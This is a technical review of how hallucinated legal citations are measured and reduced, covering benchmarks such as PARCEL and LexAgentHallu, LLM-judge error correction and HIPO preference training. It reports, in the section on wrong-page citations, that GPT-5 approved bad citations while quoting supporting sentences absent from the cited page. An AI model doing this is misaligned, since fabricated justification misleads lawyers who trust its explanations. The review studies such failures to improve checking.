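*CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese test of whether citations support the sentences they follow, with 500 questions from the public and 500 from the national legal qualification exam. A search program finds statutes and past cases in a collection of about 500,000 documents. Another program selects the answer's sentences that contain legal terms or name legal entities, and attaches each statute to the sentence most similar to it. For the exam questions, it also attaches up to three past cases.

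A language model then scores whether the sentence follows from the source. For past cases, the model compares the facts, the illegal acts and the legal outcome separately. This is useful because a case with similar facts may have ended differently.

Giving a model the retrieved statutes seems to make its sentences fit the law better. On questions from the public, Llama 3 8B's entailment score was 67.4 when it answered from memory and 86.7 when it had the statutes while writing. Qwen2 7B's score rose from 72.4 to 77.6 with the same change, and to 82.8 when it instead wrote a first draft, used that draft to help find statutes, and then revised the draft using them.

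However, the score does not fully measure whether an answer is well supported. The program attaches only one statute to each answer to the public, at the sentence that most resembles the statute, so the other sentences go unchecked. An answer written from memory can still earn a good score for a citation that the program added afterwards. The judge, DISC-LawLLM, was also one of the models tested, although it did not come first.

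### How PARCEL builds its claims

PARCEL, the test set in *When Citations Mislead?*, checks support more directly. It gives a model a full court opinion and one claim about it, and asks whether the opinion supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The claims imitate the parenthetical summaries that follow citations in legal writing.

To see how lawyers write these summaries, M. Mikail Demir and M. Abdullah Canbaz collected 85 briefs from New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, and used a language model to extract more than 700 summaries. They removed quotations and simple factual statements and kept the remaining 180 as examples of style. They then used a model to write 849 supported claims from 85 of the court's 2024 and 2025 decisions. The claims cover rules, reasoning, facts, the treatment of earlier cases and brief descriptions of the proceedings.

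Next, the model was given the full opinion and altered the supported claims in seven ways. This produced 1,698 refuted claims and 849 that the opinion neither supports nor refutes, labelled "not found". The full set has 3,396 claims.

The table shows the seven changes applied to an invented claim, "holding that Section 12 lets a tenant withhold rent if the landlord received written notice". The last column gives the published average accuracy of the seven models.

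| Change | Altered claim | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | "...that Section 15 lets a tenant withhold rent...", where the opinion applies Section 15 to something else | Refuted | 91% |
| Reversed result | "...that Section 12 does not let a tenant withhold rent..." | Refuted | 96% |
| Changed condition | "...whether or not the landlord received written notice" | Refuted | 97% |
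| Swapped authority | The same rule, presented as the dissent's view | Refuted | 86% |
| Phantom citation | "...following" an earlier case that the opinion never cites | Not found | 72% |
| Unaddressed argument | "declining to decide whether the tenant had waived the right", which nobody had raised | Not found | 80% |
| Missing detail | "affirming a judgment entered in March 2021", a date that the opinion does not give | Not found | 81% |

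A phantom citation in PARCEL is one that does not appear in the opinion. It may still name a real case, so searching a case database might not reveal the error.

### How often unsupported claims pass

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but wrongly approving a claim is usually more dangerous than wrongly questioning one. Demir and Canbaz therefore report a false entailment rate (FER), which is the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes as supported:

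FER = P(checker answers "supported" | the claim is refuted or not found)

They also give the rate separately for refuted and not-found claims. Because the set has twice as many refuted claims as not-found claims, the overall rate is two-thirds of the refuted-claim rate plus one-third of the not-found-claim rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Overall FER | Refuted claims passed | Not-found claims passed |
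|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.93 | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Across all the models, 15.4% of not-found claims were accepted as supported, compared with 4.3% of refuted ones. A model can reject a refuted claim by finding the passage it conflicts with, but to reject a not-found claim, it has to establish that no passage in the opinion supports it.

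The size of this gap depends heavily on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, which passed almost half of the not-found claims. Without it, the average pass rate for these claims falls from 15.4% to 9.9%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two rates are nearly equal. Phantom citations have the lowest average accuracy partly because Llama labelled only 24% of them correctly, while Gemini 3 Flash labelled 95% correctly. Phantom citations were the hardest kind of not-found claim for only three of the seven models.

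The overall rate also depends on the mix of claims. With equal numbers of refuted and not-found claims, Llama's FER would be 26.6% instead of 19.2%. The separate rates are therefore more useful than the overall rate for predicting how a checker will do on other material.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because all seven were wrong on only eight claims. But a simple majority vote could do slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), while Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about 3%.

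### Claims that are true in law but absent from the opinion

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and found that models often relied on prior legal knowledge. In one case, the opinion stated that the defendant had violated Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a), and the claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The provision covers that offense, but the opinion never used those words, so the correct label was "not found". Models frequently chose "supported".

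This example is debatable because many lawyers would accept the description. The opinion names the provision, and anyone can look up what it covers. Taranukhin and Shwartz's label of "inferential support" would fit this case well. Some of PARCEL's false entailments may therefore be reasonable readings that its strict labels do not allow.

The habit is more harmful when the opinion contains no such link. Suppose a brief cites a case for the rule that tenants may withhold rent. The rule is good law, but the court in that case decided only a question about court fees. A checker that knows the rule may approve the citation. The lawyer has then misstated a precedent to the court, and the other side can point this out, though the client may still win on the law.

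An opinion can fully support a claim that is no longer law because a later court overruled the opinion. PARCEL cannot detect this because it compares each claim with a single opinion. *CaseFacts* (2026), a test on US Supreme Court cases, has a separate "overruled" verdict, which requires the system to also find the later case.

### What PARCEL leaves out

A model wrote every claim in the final set from the decisions of one court. Such claims may be easier for models to recognize than the summaries lawyers write about cases they want to use. The researchers also left out quotations, very short decisions, and decisions that triggered the model's safety filters, such as those describing sexual violence or killings in detail. They do not report having legal experts check the final labels. Each label comes from the instruction that produced the claim, so a claim would be mislabeled if the model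 failed to alter it as instructed.

The test may also favor Gemini 3 Flash, which extracted the lawyers' summaries, according to the paper, and apparently wrote the claims too. It came first in the test and recognized almost all of the supported claims. It may be the best checker, but it may also be better at judging claims it wrote. A second set of claims written by a different model would help separate the two explanations.

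### Real citations with the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tests a model on about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged, and in others replaced the cited case or changed only the page number. Verma then gave the model the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim.

The table shows five of the fourteen model configurations on court opinions.

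| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 44.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The wrong cases in this table were unrelated to the text, so almost any reader would notice them. When Verma substituted a case cited nearby in the same opinion, the fourteen configurations caught 74% to 93% of the substitutions. A wrong page from the right case is even harder to catch, because it usually concerns the same dispute and area of law. This error is less harmful than most of PARCEL's, since another page of the case does support the claim, but it is a good test of whether the checker checks the claim against the text it is given.

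The checker often misses citations that lead to the wrong page. In one example, the claim was that courts must analyse statements in context, but the altered citation led to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a supporting sentence that the page does not contain. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation referred to text that was not on the page, which would falsely reassure a lawyer who read only the explanation.

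Verma then told the models to verify that the cited page itself supported the claim. Every configuration caught more of the wrong pages but also flagged more of the valid citations. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning caught 73.2% of wrong pages, up from 59.8%, and flagged 19.5% of valid citations, up from 13.1%. Verma concludes that the instruction makes models flag more citations in general rather than better distinguish wrong pages from valid ones. This is true of most of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages while flagging only one point more of the valid citations.

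Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to incorrect labels. Three legal analysts reviewed 23 citations from each source and agreed with the intended label 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Labels can be wrong because a randomly chosen page sometimes supports the claim, or because the judge's original page number was wrong.

### Other tests of LLM judges

How closely LeMAJ, Enguehard and colleagues' judge for contract questions, agreed with lawyers depended heavily on the measure. On the company's own contracts, its correctness scores matched the lawyers' scores 95% of the time, but the correlation between the two was only 0.26. More than 90% of the answers were typically fully correct, so a judge that gave every answer full marks would also have matched most of the time. On public contracts, the correlation was 0.70. The researchers had added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers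 to that set of 170, and these may have been easier to spot than natural errors.

The same study shows that lawyers are not a perfect standard either. Two reviewers agreed on correctness for 77% of the answers when they used a five-point scale, and for 88% when they labelled each claim separately. They agreed on relevance only about half the time, and labelling claims separately hardly improved this.

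Enguehard and colleagues propose letting lawyers skip the answers that the judge scores highly, which they estimate could cut review time on the company's contracts by up to half. Skipping them is safe only if the judge rarely gives a high score to an answer with a serious error, because nobody would check the high-scoring answers again.

Two further tests cover complete answers with their sources. Trautmann and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make small, unsupported changes to answers that legal professionals had checked. Their best method for telling the two versions apart reached an F1 score of 0.8, averaged over both classes. *Fact or Fiction?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, tested five models on answers with planted errors and on real answers from Westlaw's research tool. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than three Llama models, and the thesis concludes that larger models can reliably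 evaluate legal answers. That conclusion seems too general given Verma's later results, in which GPT-4o caught almost every wrong case but also flagged about a third of the valid citations in court opinions.

### What checker errors do to a measured rate

Suppose a legal research tool makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 (5%) have no support in the cited opinion, all of the not-found kind. Suppose also that the checker performs like the seven PARCEL models together, passing 15.4% of the unsupported claims and flagging 2.2% of the supported ones.

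| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 21 | 63 |
| Passed | 8 | 929 | 937 |

The measured rate is 6.3% instead of 5%, and a third of the flags are wrong because there are 19 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, even though the checker rarely flags a supported claim. With PARCEL's own mix of refuted and not-found claims, the measured rate would be 6.7%, and 31% of the flags would be wrong.

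The result is much worse with the error rates that Verma found on real citations. If the 50 bad citations have wrong pages, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning would flag 154 citations, only 30 of them correctly, and the measured rate would be about three times the true one. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag 57, which is close to the true number of 50, but only 18 of those flags would be right. Its 39 false flags and 32 missed bad citations would largely cancel out in the total, as opposite errors did in Min and colleagues' tests.

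### Correcting the rate

If researchers know how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978. Adapted to unsupported claims, it is:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

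The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported claims it flags. In the PARCEL example, these are 84.6% and 2.2%, so the corrected rate is (6.3 − 2.2) ÷ (84.6 − 2.2), or 5%.

Researchers have to estimate both rates from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have also labelled. This adds uncertainty that published hallucination rates usually leave out. Suppose lawyers label 100 supported claims, of which the checker flags 2, and 100 unsupported claims, of which it flags 85. If the checker flags 63 of the 1,000 claims in the main test, the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is 5.2%. But the 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' method runs from 0% to about 8.5%, so the lawyers' 200 labels are not enough to show that the tool hallucinates at all.

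Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. If lawyers labelled 1,000 supported claims and the checker flagged 20, the interval would narrow to about 3.2% to 7.5%. Labelling 1,000 unsupported claims instead would barely narrow it. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling a small pilot set first, then adding labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. The calibration set does not need the same proportion of errors as the main test.

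The formula is also unreliable when a checker is weak. If the catch rate is only slightly higher than the false alarm rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. In the extreme case, the checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer transactions rather than law, found this in one batch of conversations and concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the material independently.

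The correction also depends on the checker having the same error rates on the new claims as on the calibration set. These rates may differ if the claims come from a different model or concern another area of law. Suppose a researcher used GPT-5.4 to check the 1,000 citations with wrong pages, measured 15.4%, and corrected it with PARCEL's error rates instead of Verma's. The corrected rate would be about 16%, slightly further from the true 5% than the uncorrected one.

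## Finding where a multi-step legal agent goes wrong

Checking a finished answer can show that a claim is wrong, but not how the error arose. A legal agent may plan its work, search for statutes, read the results and keep notes before it writes an answer, and a mistake at any step can carry over into later ones.

### Four designs for a legal agent

Many agents build on *ReAct* (2022), in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. A ReAct agent asked whether an act is fraud might reason that it needs the definition of the offence, search the statutes, read the result, and repeat this process until it can answer. In Plan-and-Execute, another general design, the model first lists the steps and then works through them.

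LawThinker and LRAS are both designed for Chinese law. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose control program forces a check after every search. The same model receives separate instructions to check whether the retrieved law is accurate, whether it fits the facts and whether the agent is following the right procedure. Confirmed law goes into a memory for later use.

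Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) built LRAS, a set of small models trained to decide when to search. They first looked at 705 exam questions that an untrained model got wrong although it had a search tool, and found that it had searched on only 28.7% of them. They then trained models on 2,675 worked examples, many with searches, and afterwards rewarded the models for correct final answers in the right format.

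### What a score for the final answer hides

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades only the final answers to 413 questions on US law. An answer passes if it meets every criterion set by practising attorneys and all its cited links are verified. The best of 13 agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the time.

On one question, about a company that had leased defective refrigerated trailers, three agents failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one required point. Kimi K2.6 made every required point but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the available marks. Drozdov and colleagues prefer to score outcomes because good research can take many paths. Outcome scores are reasonable for choosing an agent but less useful for repairing one, because they count all three answers as failures even though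 a developer would have to fix something different in each agent.

A correct answer can also rest on an error. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a man who has paid child support learns that he is not the father and asks whether he can reclaim the money. A model that answered without checks correctly said yes, but relied on Article 985 of China's Civil Code instead of Article 122. Such grading can be disputed, though. Both articles let people reclaim a benefit that someone else has gained without a legal basis, and Article 985 adds exceptions, so a lawyer could defend either citation.

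Errors at one stage of a case can also affect later stages. *LegalWorld* (2026), which takes agents through Chinese civil disputes from consultation and drafting to two levels of court, found links between stages that tests of a single stage cannot detect.

### How LexAgentHallu labels errors

LexAgentHallu, released by Zhou and colleagues in September 2026, grades an agent's whole trajectory: its recorded reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. It has 3,414 questions on Chinese law, 1,872 objective and 1,542 open-ended. Taxonomies for single answers cover only errors about the law, and LexAgentHallu adds a second layer for errors in how the agent works.

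| Layer | Category | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Authority | 4 | Citing a non-existent article of the Civil Code |
| Law | Doctrine | 6 | Calling a contract voidable when it is void |
| Law | Procedural law | 5 | Giving 10 days for a civil appeal instead of 15 |
| Law | Application to the facts | 4 | Confusing an agent with the company it acts for |
| Process | Planning and reasoning | 5 | Settling on a criminal charge before reading all the facts |
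| Process | Memory | 1 | Misremembering an amount that the user gave |
| Process | Tools | 2 | Reading only the first of five statutes that a search returned |

Some of the process errors are not hallucinations in the usual sense. For example, repeating an identical search counts as an error even if the agent then states the law correctly.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a checklist for each question from an expert-verified reference answer, and legal experts then corrected it. Each checklist states which of the 19 classes of legal error could apply and what a correct answer must contain or avoid. An LLM judge checks each trajectory with seven prompts, one per error category, and reports whether each error occurs, at which steps, and where it began. The checklists do not cover process errors, so the judge uses general definitions for those.

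### Frequency, density and right answers for wrong reasons

One published checklist concerns a salesperson, Xiao Zhang, whose company has not authorized him to sign contracts worth more than 500,000 yuan. He signs one for a million yuan and stamps it with the company's seal. The client had asked the finance department about him, and it had confirmed his job without mentioning the limit. Under Article 172 of the Civil Code, the contract binds the company because the client had good reason to believe he had authority. Twelve of the 19 legal classes apply to this question, and those that don't include the five on procedural law.

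Suppose an agent correctly concludes that the contract is valid, but cites Article 171, which covers ordinary unauthorized agents. It also states that the company must have been at fault, which the rule does not require. Earlier, it read only the first of several statutes its search returned. The trajectory therefore contains two classes of legal error and one of process error.

LexAgentHallu's main measures are:

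hallucination frequency = trajectories with at least one error ÷ all trajectories

hallucination density = average of (classes of error found ÷ classes that could apply)

Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason rate = correct answers with at least one error in the trajectory ÷ all correct answers

Xiao Zhang's case counts in full towards the frequency, as it would in an answer-level rate. Its density of legal errors is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%, using the number of applicable classes as the denominator, as the paper's text does. The note to the paper's formula refers instead to all the classes in the layer, which would give 2 ÷ 19, or 11%. Density also differs from a claim-level rate because it counts classes of error, so an agent that invents three statutes has made only one class of error.

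Zhou and colleagues calculate separate Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason rates for legal and process errors, using only objective questions. If the question about Xiao Zhang had been multiple choice, this trajectory would have counted towards both rates.

### Results for 18 agents

The 18 agents are five models, each run with ReAct, Plan-and-Execute and LawThinker, plus three sizes of LRAS. Their overall hallucination frequency ranged from 0.890, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with ReAct, to 0.987, for Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker. The density of legal errors ranged from 0.258 to 0.355. At those densities, one trajectory on a question with 12 applicable classes would contain three or four kinds of legal error.

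On average, 68% of correct answers came with at least one legal error and 37% with at least one process error. Legal error rates were similar across agents, from 61% to 78%, while process error rates ranged from 7% to 85%. Choosing the right option was therefore weak evidence of sound legal reasoning, even for the strongest models.

The LRAS models made process errors in reaching at most 10% of their correct answers, but made legal errors in reaching 66% to 67%. They have only a search tool, so they have fewer opportunities to misuse tools. Their training also did not discourage wrong reasons, because a correct answer in the right format earned the full reward regardless of how the model reached it.

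### Why 0.89 is not a natural error rate

Zhou and colleagues chose closed-ended questions that models find hard. Six models each attempted every candidate question four times, and a question stayed in the test only if all 24 attempts failed. Suppose such a filter keeps 100 of 1,000 exam questions, and an agent hallucinates on 89 of those 100 but on only 90 of the other 900. The agent's hallucination rate would be 89% on the test and about 18% on the full exam.

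The filter probably raises the Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason rate as well, since a correct choice on a very hard question is more likely to be a lucky guess. It also tends to keep questions whose answer key is wrong, because every good model is marked wrong on them. Experts rechecked the answers, but two people did all the annotation in roughly 170 to 250 hours, or three to four and a half minutes per question.

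Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because open-ended questions were not subject to this filter. Nearly every trajectory contained a legal error on two tasks that require long written analysis, compared with about 82% on legal knowledge questions. Longer answers leave more room for mistakes, as in ClaimRAG-LAW.

Checking for many classes of error also makes the frequency sensitive to false alarms. If the judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of 12 applicable classes, it would report a legal error in 46% of error-free trajectories.

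### How reliable the labels are

Three legal experts reviewed 1,395 of the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them 86.9% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 95.1% of the time. The published results do not separate false alarms from missed errors, so readers cannot correct the rates for the judge's mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues also do not report whether the judge identifies the right step. Evidence from outside law suggests that this is difficult. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could find the step responsible for a wrong answer. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases. Five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors. Human annotators initially agreed on the step 77.9% of the time. The test left out easy cases and its models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

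*AgentHallu* defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right. This definition doesn't work when the agent reaches a right answer through wrong reasoning, because the answer is already correct. LexAgentHallu can label errors in these cases because it evaluates the reasoning separately from the answer.

Another approach is to compare what each part of a system writes with the material it was given. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did this for systems that write research reports on general subjects. Its method traced errors to the same place as human annotators for 75% of the relevant sentences.

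In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 70.8% of sampled sentences from the note-taking component contained mistakes, compared with 30.9% from the report-writing component. Yet the report-writing component introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. The component with the highest error rate may therefore not be the one to fix first. Hirsch and colleagues instructed the report-writing component to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of notes. These changes raised the share of claims supported by their citations by 5%.

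### Errors that occur together

Zhou and colleagues measure whether two classes of error tend to appear in the same trajectory:

lift = share of trajectories with both errors ÷ (share with one × share with the other)

A lift of 1 means that two errors occur together as often as chance would predict. Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal had a lift of 2.82. The highest lift, 7.07, was between confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up doctrinal positions. Zhou and colleagues infer that such errors share a cause, and suggest using common errors as early warnings of rarer ones.

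Some of this clustering may occur only because the error classes apply to the same questions. Suppose that 40% of questions concern procedure, and that on these an agent gets the deadline and the appeal route wrong 20% of the time each, independently. Each error then occurs in 8% of all trajectories, and both occur in 1.6%. The lift is 2.5, although neither error makes the other more likely. Calculating lift only on questions where both classes apply would remove this effect.

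### Whether extra steps help

The table shows the share of trajectories with at least one legal error and at least one process error.

| Model | Legal: ReAct | Legal: Plan-and-Execute | Legal: LawThinker | Process: ReAct | Process: Plan-and-Execute | Process: LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.601 | 0.666 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.627 |
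| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.875 | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.742 | 0.829 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.877 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.944 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.931 |

GPT-5.4 was the only model that made process errors less often with LawThinker than with ReAct. The other four made them more often, although for two of them the difference was about one percentage point. Zhou and colleagues still conclude that LawThinker excels at suppressing process errors.

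LawThinker's checks barely changed how often GPT-5.4 made a legal error, but they slightly reduced the density of its legal errors, from 0.302 to 0.279. The density fell by a similar amount for Gemini 3.1 Pro and rose for the three Qwen models.

Extra steps probably hurt weaker models because each step is another chance for error. The judge counts malformed and repeated tool calls as errors, and one rule about tool order applies only to LawThinker. Zhou and colleagues also tested LawThinker without its memory tools, which may have made it perform worse, and suppressed the models' built-in reasoning, so the judge could not detect any errors there.

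LawThinker did better in its developers' own tests, which simulated legal work using Qwen3-32B. In criminal trials, it scored 40.4 out of 100 for the law it cited, compared with 34.5 for ReAct and 33.9 for the model without tools. Its lead was much larger for following the required format of a complaint, where it scored 87.7, compared with 50.1 for ReAct and 71.4 for the model without tools. Because ReAct did worse on format than the model without tools, Yang and colleagues warn that retrieval without checks can make a model worse at following procedure.

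Both sets of tests suggest that LawThinker's checks help the agent follow procedure more than they help it apply the law correctly. This is probably because the agent can confirm the wording of Article 172 by looking it up, but has to judge whether the article fits the facts. The same model makes that judgement again during the check and may repeat its mistake.

Agents do need some steps. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues, removing tools lowered the pass rate by an average of 22.5 percentage points. But among agents with tools, those that used them more were not more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and passed 15.5% of the time. These agents run different models, so the comparison does not show how more steps would affect any one of them.

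The comparison between LawThinker and ReAct is more informative because it uses the same model for both. It suggests testing checking steps with the model that will carry them out before adding them, and counting legal errors separately from process errors. With GPT-5.4, LawThinker reduced process errors by 14 percentage points, but nine in ten trajectories still contained a legal error.

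## Training models to cite statutes correctly

Developers can train a model further so that it recalls the law more accurately, instead of adding checks while it works, as LawThinker does. The method with the most detailed results for statutes is HIPO (Hard Sample-aware Iterative Direct Preference Optimization), which Hu and colleagues introduced together with LegalHalBench. It combines two standard techniques, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

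### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model questions with good answers and adjusts it to make those answers more likely. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss:

SFT loss = −Σ log P(next word | question and answer so far)

The sum has one term for each word of the good answer. If the model gives the correct article number a probability of 10%, that number adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 90%.

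SFT does not tell the model which of its own mistakes to avoid. Preference methods do this with pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The older approach trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. It compares the model in training, M, with a frozen earlier copy, M₀:

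DPO loss = −log σ(β log [M(preferred) ÷ M₀(preferred)] − β log [M(rejected) ÷ M₀(rejected)])

M(preferred) is the probability the model assigns to the whole preferred answer, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the loss falls to 0.13.

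The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.13 if the log-probability of the preferred answer fell by 5 and that of the rejected answer fell by 25. This is a weakness for quoting statutes word for word, where the right wording has to become likely in absolute terms. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the frozen copy of the model and compares the average log-probability per word of the two answers.

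### HIPO's training data

Hu and colleagues created 16,032 training examples, 12,149 of them from questions in CAIL2018, a public Chinese dataset. The dataset's answers were uninformative and cited no statutes, so the researchers had GPT-4-turbo write new answers. It sometimes invented provisions, so a program searched a database for the real provision most similar to each one cited, and GPT-4-turbo revised the answer to match. The most similar provision is usually, but not always, the right replacement.

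These questions left many provisions uncovered. For each of the other 3,883 examples, GPT-4-turbo received a provision, wrote a question that the provision could answer, and answered it using the provision's text. The prompts specified varied styles, such as an emotional first-person account or a neutral one.

Three lawyers reviewed 100 examples and rated fewer than 4% as low quality, meaning that the provisions were wrong, the advice was unhelpful or the example had no practical use. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be around 8%.

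### Three rounds of harder questions

The model first goes through SFT on these examples. It then goes through three rounds of HIPO, each with four steps:

1. The current model answers the training questions.
2. A program checks the cited statutes with NHSR, which requires the right name, number and text. It also measures how similar the answer is to the training answer. If the statutes are all correct and the similarity is above a threshold, the program drops the question as mastered.
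3. Each remaining question becomes a preference pair, with the training answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one.
4. The model trains on these pairs, using the previous round's model as the frozen copy.

A question drops out only if the model's answer passes both tests. So an answer that cites the law perfectly can still become the rejected one if its advice is worded differently from GPT-4-turbo's. In that case, training changes the model's style without correcting any legal errors.

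HIPO adds a form of the SFT loss to the DPO loss:

HIPO loss = −h × [log M(preferred) ÷ length of preferred answer] − log σ(β log [M(preferred) ÷ M₀(preferred)] − β log [M(rejected) ÷ M₀(rejected)])

The first term makes the preferred answer itself more likely, which addresses the weakness of DPO. Its weight, h, depends on the hallucinated statutes in the rejected answer. Hu and colleagues describe h as an "indicator function" of the hallucination rate, so h could be the rate itself or a switch between 0 and 1.

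The published method contains two apparent misprints. The formula divides one logarithm by another instead of taking the logarithm of the ratio, which would train the model away from the preferred answer. If that answer's log-probability rose from −60 to −50, the correct term would rise from 0 to 10, but the printed one would fall from 1 to 0.83. As printed, the algorithm also trains the model only when an answer has no hallucinations, the reverse of the explanation in the text. The improved scores suggest that the program used the correct versions.

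### Results on LegalHalBench

Hu and colleagues trained two small Chinese models from 2024.

| Model and training | NHSR | Relevance (0–10) | Truthfulness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, no further training | 6.5% | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| SFT | 26.9% | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 28.7% | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| SFT and SimPO | 31.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| SFT and HIPO | 38.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, no further training | 7.5% | 5.6 | 8.6 |
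| SFT | 24.2% | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| SFT and DPO | 24.7% | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| SFT and SimPO | 28.5% | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| SFT and HIPO | 27.4% | 5.9 | 9.2 |

SFT produced about two-thirds of the total gain in NHSR for GLM4 and more than four-fifths for Qwen2. HIPO was clearly the best method for GLM4, but for Qwen2, SimPO's NHSR was about one percentage point higher than HIPO's. The paper reports no repeated runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

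SFT alone lowered Qwen2's relevance score. The model may have learned to quote real provisions without learning when to use them. Part of the drop could also come from the scoring, which uses separate prompts for real and hallucinated provisions.

### Which parts of HIPO matter

Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes to the NHSR of GLM4.

| Version | NHSR |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.9% |
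| HIPO without dropping mastered questions | 28.5% |
| HIPO with the ordinary DPO loss | 32.9% |
| HIPO after one round | 32.4% |
| HIPO after two rounds | 33.9% |
| HIPO after three rounds | 38.4% |

Dropping mastered questions seems to matter most. Without this step, HIPO did no better than ordinary DPO. One likely reason is that the model's correct answers then become rejected ones, so training pushes the model away from what it already does well.

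Hu and colleagues also report a version "without iteration", which scored 26.9%. Its results are identical to those of SFT alone on all five reported measures, so it appears to leave out the whole second stage. It therefore does not show what repeating the rounds adds. That can be seen from the scores after each round, which rise each time.

These scores also allow a stricter comparison with DPO and SimPO, which may have had only one round of training each. After one round, HIPO was one point ahead of SimPO on GLM4, but on Qwen2 it scored 24.4%, slightly below DPO and four points below SimPO. Part of HIPO's advantage may therefore come from more training. Hu and colleagues write that progress levels off after the third round, but they publish no scores for later rounds, and GLM4 improved more in the third round than in the second.

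### Better knowledge or a better fit to the test

HIPO uses the same measure, NHSR, to filter its training questions and to report its main result. A model can raise its NHSR by learning more law or by learning to quote in a form that the program accepts. If the untrained GLM4 often paraphrased provisions accurately, some of its apparent improvement is a change of format. Lawyers could help to separate the two effects by reviewing citations from before and after training without knowing which were which.

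GPT-4-turbo also wrote the training answers, drafted reference answers for the test, scored relevance and truthfulness, and compared the HIPO model's answers with those of other models. In these comparisons, the HIPO model won or drew against GPT-4o more than 75% of the time. If GPT-4-turbo rates answers in its own style more highly, it would favour the HIPO model, which was trained to imitate it. The comparisons are also not evidence about hallucination, because the scoring guide gives points for relevant provisions even if they are invented. NHSR relies mainly on fixed rules, so bias in the judge affects it much less.

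LawBench, a test by other researchers, provides some independent evidence of improvement. On its case analysis questions, accuracy rose from 54.4% for the untrained GLM4 to 63.0% after HIPO. These questions are multiple-choice, so they measure legal ability but not the accuracy of citations.

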